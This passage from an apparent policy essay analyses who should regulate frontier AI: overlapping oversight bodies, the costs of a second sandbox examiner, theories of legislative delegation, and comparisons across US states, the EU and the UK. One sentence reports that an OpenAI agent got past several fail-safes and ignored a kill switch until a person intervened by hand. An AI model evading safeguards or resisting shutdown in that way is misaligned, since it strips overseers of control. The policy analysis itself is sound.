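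Bodies with overlapping responsibilities can also wait for one another. If an auditor reports during a test that one of the sandbox's two barriers has failed, the developer's board may assume that the agency will step in if the problem is serious. The agency may wait for the auditor's final report, and a state attorney general may wait for the agency. A court can't act until someone sues. Each has a defensible reason to wait, and the test continues in the meantime. The statute should therefore name who must act first and by when, and let another body act if the first misses the deadline.

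Officials may also guard powers they are not using. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

### When a second check is worth its cost

Some bills deliberately avoid overlap. Like the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft would let only the Commerce Department act against a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under Anthropic's version, the department would first have to persuade a federal judge, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A single route prevents contradictory orders and protects developers from arbitrary ones. But if the Commerce Department missed a danger, no other federal agency could order a halt on that ground. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security, according to Roll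 Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). If Congress passed that bill and one of the Commerce Department bills, a court might have to decide which one governed.

Whether a second check is worth its cost depends largely on how independent it is of the first. Suppose a developer's sandbox has a 1% chance each year of containing a flaw that would cause a $100 billion catastrophe unless an examiner found it. One examiner who misses 10% of such flaws leaves an expected loss of $100 million a year. A second examiner who also misses 10%, independently of the first, reduces that to $10 million, saving $90 million a year.

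Two examiners who rely on the same test data from the developer will often miss the same flaws. If the data hides four flaws in every 100 from both of them, and each misses ten in total, the second examiner saves only about $56 million. If each is instead less careful because the other is there, and misses 30 in every 100, together they miss nine, and the second examiner saves just $10 million.

A second examiner also causes delays. If each examiner wrongly stops one safe test in 20, and the developer runs 20 tests a year, the second adds about one wrongful halt a year. At $10 million per halt plus $5 million for the examiner's work, the second examiner costs about $15 million a year. That is worth paying even if both examiners use the same data, but not if each relies on the other to be careful. If the worst possible accident would cost only $10 million, a second examiner would save at most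 $9,000 a year, far less than it would cost.

These dollar figures probably understate the case for a second check on catastrophic risks, because a pandemic can't be undone the way a mistaken halt can be reversed on appeal. An order to stop may also fail. Tom's Hardware reports that one OpenAI agent got past several fail-safes and did not respond to a kill switch until someone intervened by hand. But delay can also do permanent harm, if a patient dies before a model helps find a treatment.

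Short halts would reduce the cost of delay. Either examiner could stop a test for 72 hours, but a named official would have to justify any longer halt to a judge. If a wrongful halt cost $1 million instead of $10 million, the second examiner would cost about $6 million a year and would be worth having even if both examiners had relaxed their scrutiny.

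## Do the criteria predict where rule-making power has gone?

A theory can be right about who should make safety rules and wrong about who will end up making them, or vice versa. An agency may be the best institution to set a safety threshold but never be given the power to do so, because legislators distrust the president who would run the agency. Developers may hold that power for years although nobody ever judged that they should.

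Shaffer thinks Komesar's framework helps people judge which institution suits a goal and, because it shows who takes part, predict which way each institution will lean. But the participation condition mostly describes what happens after a decision has reached an institution. To predict which institution will get the decision, we also need to explain why legislators give power away, and to whom.

### Why legislators give power away

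When Congress debated the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, members disagreed about whether courts or a commission should enforce the new railway rules. *Legislative Choice of Regulatory Forms* (Fiorina, 1982) surveys the reasons legislators might prefer an agency. They might believe that agencies work better, favour administrators for ideological reasons, be unsure how regulation will work out in practice, or want to escape the political costs of regulating directly.

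The wish to avoid blame seems especially relevant to frontier AI. A legislator who votes to ban a popular model angers its customers, and one who votes to allow it may be blamed for an accident. If she votes for a law against "unreasonable risk" and leaves an agency to define the term, both sides can blame the agency. Fiorina doubted that legislators delegate because modern problems are too complex for them. He thought politicians find the time to master a complex subject when they have a reason to. He offered these ideas only as possibilities.

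*The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran, 1999) gave complexity more weight and tested its effect. It compares Congress to a company deciding whether to make a part or buy it. Writing the details of a law takes time, and committee members trade favours along the way, but delegating the details gives some control to officials who answer to the president. Epstein and O'Halloran therefore predict that Congress will delegate most where its own process works worst. Airline safety is an example, because it requires expertise and brings legislators little credit when planes land safely but a lot of scrutiny when one crashes. But members of Congress write tax law in great detail, because they can win support by giving a particular industry a tax break.

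Frontier AI safety resembles airline safety in several ways, which seems to favour delegation. But Epstein and O'Halloran also assumed that legislators and presidents want much the same thing from airlines, and that failures are easy to see. Members of Congress and President Trump disagree about AI rules, however, and OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in June 2026 that nobody outside the company knew about.

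To test their theory, they scored how much discretion each of 257 important federal laws from 1947 to 1992 gave the executive:

d = r − r × (k ÷ 14)

Here r is the share of the law's main provisions that delegate power, and k is how many of 14 kinds of constraint the law contains, such as expiry dates, public hearings and rights of appeal. If 10 of 40 provisions delegate power and the law contains seven kinds of constraint, the score is 12.5%. The average score was 18%. Scores were about four percentage points lower when the president's party did not control both houses of Congress, which is a modest effect but more than a fifth of the average. Scores were higher for complex subjects, but complexity was measured mainly by counting committee hearings, which may also reflect how controversial a subject is.

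In *Legislative Allocation of Delegated Power*, the legal scholar Stephenson (2006) treated delegating to either an agency or the courts as a gamble, whereas Fiorina had at first treated only the agency as one. An agency tends to take one political outlook on all the questions a statute leaves open, but a new president can change that outlook. Judges differ from one another, so their rulings on separate questions vary more, but each ruling tends to last. Stephenson cites evidence that he calls suggestive but not conclusive. The Supreme Court overturned fewer than two of its own interpretations of statutes a year between 1961 and 1987, while in 1995 alone federal appeals courts decided 24 cases about agencies that had revised theirs.

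A simplified version of his model shows why this matters to a legislator who dislikes risk. Suppose a statute leaves N equally important questions open for T presidential terms. An agency answers all of them in the same spirit each term, while a court answers each one once and for all. If σ² is the variance of any single decision, meaning how far it is likely to stray from what she expects, the variance of the total is

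agency: N² × T × σ²

court: T² × N × σ²

The agency is the safer choice when there are fewer questions than terms. With three questions over six terms, the total variance is 54σ² for the agency and 108σ² for the court, because good and bad outcomes are more likely to offset each other across six administrations than across three lasting rulings. With 12 questions over two terms, the total variance is 288σ² for the agency and 48σ² for the court, so the court is much safer.

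Stephenson also allowed for the harm that inconsistency itself does. This favours courts where companies must make large investments they can't reverse and want the law to stay the same, and an agency where rules work only as a set or need to be uniform across the country. A permanent federal law on frontier AI would probably leave a few large questions open for decades, such as which models to cover and when to stop a release, so Stephenson's model favours an agency. It would favour courts more if the law expired after three years.

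He derived these results from assumptions and did not test them on statutes. He also wrote when *Chevron* still let agencies change their interpretation of an ambiguous law. Since *Loper Bright*, a judge may settle the statute's meaning, so a legislator who chooses an agency also takes on some of the risk of choosing the courts.

The choice of institution may also affect how much of the policy legislators write themselves. *Legislating for Litigation* argues that legislators who rely on lawsuits to enforce a statute have reason to put more of the policy into its text, because courts are harder to supervise afterwards.

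### Four predictions

These models and the participation condition together give four predictions about frontier AI. Each needs a result that would count against it, because otherwise any outcome could seem to confirm it.

When few voters are paying attention, rule-making power will probably stay with developers or go to standards bodies. Legislators earn little credit for a safeguard voters have never heard of, while developers will notice its cost. A statute that was costly to developers and passed without much public attention would be evidence against this prediction.

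The criteria predict that when public attention is intense, legislators will pass a statute but delegate its details. Passing a statute then earns them credit, but writing the details still requires expertise and makes enemies. The prediction would be wrong if they instead wrote every detail themselves or did nothing.

We would expect developers to favour the venue that costs their opponents the most, even if it also costs developers more. Suppose a rule would cost a developer $400 million. The developer has a 50% chance of blocking it in a venue where public groups can afford to take part, and an 80% chance in one where they can't. Moving to the second venue is worth $120 million to the developer, so it would be willing to spend an extra $10 million on lobbying there. If developers regularly took disputes to venues where public groups are strong, that would be evidence against this prediction.

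The last prediction is that legislators who distrust the executive will delegate less to it. This prediction would fail if they gave broad discretion to a president or governor they oppose.

### Seven jurisdictions

The table applies these predictions to federal law, four states, the EU and the UK. Colorado's law did not cover frontier AI, but it shows what happened when companies and the federal government attacked a state AI law.

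| Jurisdiction | Prediction | Outcome | Fit | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal US law | Developers keep the rules while few voters follow the subject, and prefer one contest in Washington | Voluntary tests and a voluntary accord, but no frontier safety statute | Good so far | Fear of losing to China |
| California | Low attention blocks a statute unless organised groups act for the public. One party controls the state, so the statute delegates freely | A statute that lets developers write their own safety frameworks and gives no agency power to revise it | Good on the statute, poor on delegation | Newsom's veto of the earlier bill |
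| New York | As in California | A statute, with lighter duties than the first draft and a new oversight office | Fairly good | Party control, since Democrats run the state |
| Illinois | As in California | A statute with compulsory audits, by auditors whom developers hire | Mixed | Two similar state laws to copy |
| Colorado | Companies weaken a law that few voters follow, and take the fight outside the state | A milder law, after a challenge in court | Good | The governor's doubts about the original act |
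| European Union | Low attention leaves the rules to standards bodies | Binding duties, with details left to the Commission, a code of practice and standards | Poor on the duties, good on the details | Existing product-safety law |
| United Kingdom | Low attention leaves developers in charge. If a statute passes, ministers get broad powers | No frontier AI bill, and voluntary testing | Good, but the second part is untested | A wish to stay close to the United States |

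The good scores are weaker evidence for the criteria than they appear. The governments in Washington, London and Denver did little or retreated, which anyone who expects governments to regulate new industries slowly would have predicted without a theory of participation. California, Illinois and the EU are more informative because legislators there did something that developers had reason to resist.

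California is the clearest problem for Epstein and O'Halloran's model. Democrats held the governor's office and both houses, so the model predicts that legislators would delegate freely. Instead, they dropped the attorney general's power to redefine "large developer" by regulation. Epstein and O'Halloran could answer that party is only a rough measure of whether legislators and an executive agree, and that Newsom's veto had already shown a disagreement. That answer is plausible but explains the case only after the fact. New York's legislators also had a governor of their own party, and they delegated a little more than California's did. Governor Hochul's signing announcement described a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that would assess large developers.

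The argument that lawsuits lead to detailed statutes fits California better. The state's attorney general enforces SB 53 in court, and legislators wrote its deadlines, thresholds and penalties into the text. But they let developers choose the safeguards, where detail would have mattered most.

A state can adopt a demanding rule without a public shock first. In Illinois, Governor Pritzker signed the audit requirement five days before the Hugging Face break-in began. The prediction about low attention holds only if advocacy groups applied the pressure that would otherwise come from the public, as they had in California.

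In the EU, the established practice of regulating product safety probably explains more than public attention does. The Commission proposed the AI Act before ChatGPT existed and modeled it on the EU's product-safety laws. According to CSIS, the EU then scrambled to modify the act to cover generative models. ChatGPT may well explain why legislators added those models, but they could amend an existing bill, while officials in a country without one would have had to draft it from scratch.

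A scramble similar to the EU's happened in Washington in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software flaws by itself. CSIS reports that National Economic Council director Kevin Hassett said the administration was considering an order allowing developers to release such models only "after they've been proven safe". The order that followed in June set up a voluntary process. Alarm among officials was evidently not enough to produce a binding rule. This is what the theory suggests, but the administration's stated priority of winning an AI race with China explains the result just as well.

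In two of the cases, companies and officials who lost in state legislatures turned to Congress, the courts and federal agencies, which supports the prediction about venues. But a company that sells one model nationwide has good reason to want a single national rule even if it has no opponents. A researcher who wanted to separate the two motives would need to find a developer that had to choose between a strict national rule and lenient but varied state rules. If the developer chose the lenient rules, uniformity was not its main concern.

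### Developers who endorsed binding rules

Developers have sometimes supported regulation, although a simple version of the theory predicts that they would oppose every rule that costs them money. CSIS notes that OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, and Anthropic later supported SB 53 and drafted a federal bill.

Self-interest could explain some of this support. Suppose a compulsory audit costs $20 million a year, and one developer already spends $18 million on a voluntary one. The rule costs that developer an extra $2 million and its less careful rivals $20 million, so the developer may gain from the rule even if it cares nothing about safety. A developer might also accept a mild statute to avoid a severe one, or offer to support federal duties in exchange for a ceiling on state laws.

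The kind of rule a developer supports is better evidence than the fact that it supports one. CSIS compared nine frameworks for frontier AI, including six state bills and part of the EU's code of practice. The two lightest were Anthropic's proposal to legislators and the voluntary commitments that 20 companies signed at the 2024 Seoul summit. Anthropic's was also the only one without security measures against model theft. CSIS thinks companies want flexibility and independence, which is close to what the theory predicts. It does not infer that they want as little safety as possible.

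The timing of OpenAI's positions also fits the prediction about venues. OpenAI asked for licensing when Congress was nowhere near passing it. In August 2024, when California's legislators were about to pass SB 1047, OpenAI opposed the bill and argued for federal rules instead. However, a company can sincerely believe that the federal government should handle national security.

Anthropic's draft bill is harder to explain, because it would let a federal judge halt one of Anthropic's own models. The company's founders may value safety enough to accept that risk. The participation condition can account for this by counting their convictions as part of their stake, but if a stake can include anything a person cares about, no endorsement could refute the theory. The condition still correctly predicts that Anthropic will take part, but not which side it will take, so these endorsements fit the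 theory only loosely but don't refute it.

### The 99–1 vote

The Senate's vote to drop the moratorium on state AI laws seems to count against the theory. Developers had a concentrated interest in the moratorium, while the public's interest in keeping state laws was diffuse, so on a crude reading of Olson, the developers should have won.

They nearly did while few people were paying attention. The House had passed the moratorium that May, by 215 votes to 214, inside a bill more than 1,000 pages long. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene later said she had voted for the bill without knowing the moratorium was in it. Finding out that a decision was coming had taken too much effort even for a member of the House, let alone for a household.

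After that, the opponents with the most to lose took part. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress against the moratorium, and 17 Republican governors joined them in June. These officials have staff, access to senators and a large personal stake in their own powers. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI copies of their voices, negotiated a shorter moratorium and then abandoned it. So the vote was mainly a victory of one group with concentrated interests over another, rather than of the many over the few, although the public was on the winning side.

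The margin also makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Once the moratorium was clearly going to fail, senators had nothing to gain by defending it, and even its main sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it. A vote a week earlier would have been much closer.

The theory is still consistent with what happened, but a prediction that considered only developers and households would have been wrong. Governments also act as interest groups when their own authority is at stake. This helps explain why preemption has been so hard to pass, and suggests that state officials will defend weak state laws as firmly as strong ones.

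### The UK's missing bill

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to bring in binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. It won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons, and in the King's Speech that July, which sets out a government's legislative plans, the new government said it would seek to establish suitable legislation. More than two years later, it has not introduced a frontier AI bill. Developers voluntarily let the AI Security Institute test their models, and the institute has no power to stop a release.

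Obstacles in Parliament can't explain this, because a British government with a large majority can usually pass what it wants, without the filibuster or veto that American legislators face. Epstein and O'Halloran's theory would also predict generous delegation. Ministers and the majority belong to the same party, so members of Parliament had little reason to fear what ministers would do with new powers.

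Low public attention explains part of it. A manifesto promise about a technical subject is easy to make, and few voters will punish a party for forgetting it. But low attention can't explain why ministers lost enthusiasm for a bill they had already announced. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that they had delayed it while they sought to align with the Trump administration. Most of the companies the bill would have bound are American, and a government that wants their investment has reason to listen to them and to Washington.

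The US government can't vote in a British election or sit on a parliamentary committee, yet it may have influenced the result more than any British household did. Komesar's condition can include it, since it has a large stake and can easily make itself heard. But in Komesar's examples people abroad usually go unheard, while here foreign companies and officials were probably among the best represented.

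The comparison between the UK and the EU is stronger evidence against an explanation based on attention alone. In 2023 both faced the same models and the same news about them, but the EU had a bill under way and the UK, which had left the EU, did not. Existing laws and procedures probably explain more of that difference than voters' views do.

### The limits of seven cases

Seven cases are too few to separate these explanations. All three states with frontier safety laws have Democratic governors and legislatures, so party control fits them about as well as participation does. Rost (2026) also had too few cases in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, which rates six arrangements for governing AI, including the British institute and the EU's AI Act. Oversight looked weaker where the AI was more capable, but those arrangements also had weaker designs. Rost could not tell which mattered,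 so he presented his patterns as hypotheses.

Rost took some precautions that would also improve a test of participation. He fixed his method of choosing cases before rating them, asked the same questions of each, and said in advance what would prove him wrong. He also checked how much one pattern depended on the case most likely to bias it. But he rated the cases alone, and he acknowledged that another analyst could reasonably disagree. The scores in the table share that weakness, and they have a more serious one in that anyone who scores these cases now already knows how they turned out.

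The cases are also linked. CSIS compared nine frameworks and found four duties in all of them: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and mitigating them. When Illinois legislators copy definitions from California and New York, their law is not a third independent test of the criteria. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts have a similar structure, so they would add less evidence than independent bills would. The failures may be linked too, if British ministers held back because of what Washington was doing.

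Nobody has good figures for what each side has at stake, least of all for what a safeguard is worth to a household. An analyst who chooses the figures after the outcome is known can therefore make either side appear to have more at stake.

Salience is the easiest variable to misuse, because if an analyst infers public indifference from the fact that no statute passed, the first prediction can't fail. The 2026 exit polls don't solve this, since they came after most of the decisions. A fair test would use surveys or counts of news stories from the months before each decision, and the analyst would choose the measure before looking at the result.

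We can test this on the next Congress by making a prediction before it acts. Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for legislation on frontier safety, among other issues, under a Republican president. If legislators delegate less to an executive they distrust, Democrats will probably write detailed duties and leave enforcement to courts, states or an independent agency, giving Trump's appointees little discretion.

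The proposals listed by Crowell & Moring would give power to different institutions. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists, and Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed also wants an independent agency. Trahan's CLAIM Act would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking. But Lieu's kill-switch bill and the FRONTIER Act would give members of Trump's cabinet emergency powers over AI systems. Under Stephenson's model, a possible reason is that these powers would outlast the current officials, and a legislator who takes a long view may expect to like some of their successors.

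Enacted laws are a better test than bills, which sponsors often write to attract attention. Data centres may offer an early comparison, because voters are already roused about them. On 9 November the Senate voted 73–25 to advance a bill that would direct the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to write protections for electricity customers. This fits the prediction that when the public is roused, legislators pass a statute and delegate the details. For frontier safety, a researcher could apply Epstein and O'Halloran's formula to whatever Congress passes and compare the score with those of earlier laws on equally technical subjects. The prediction about distrust would have failed if a Democratic Congress gave Trump's officials as much discretion as Congress usually gives a president of its own party.
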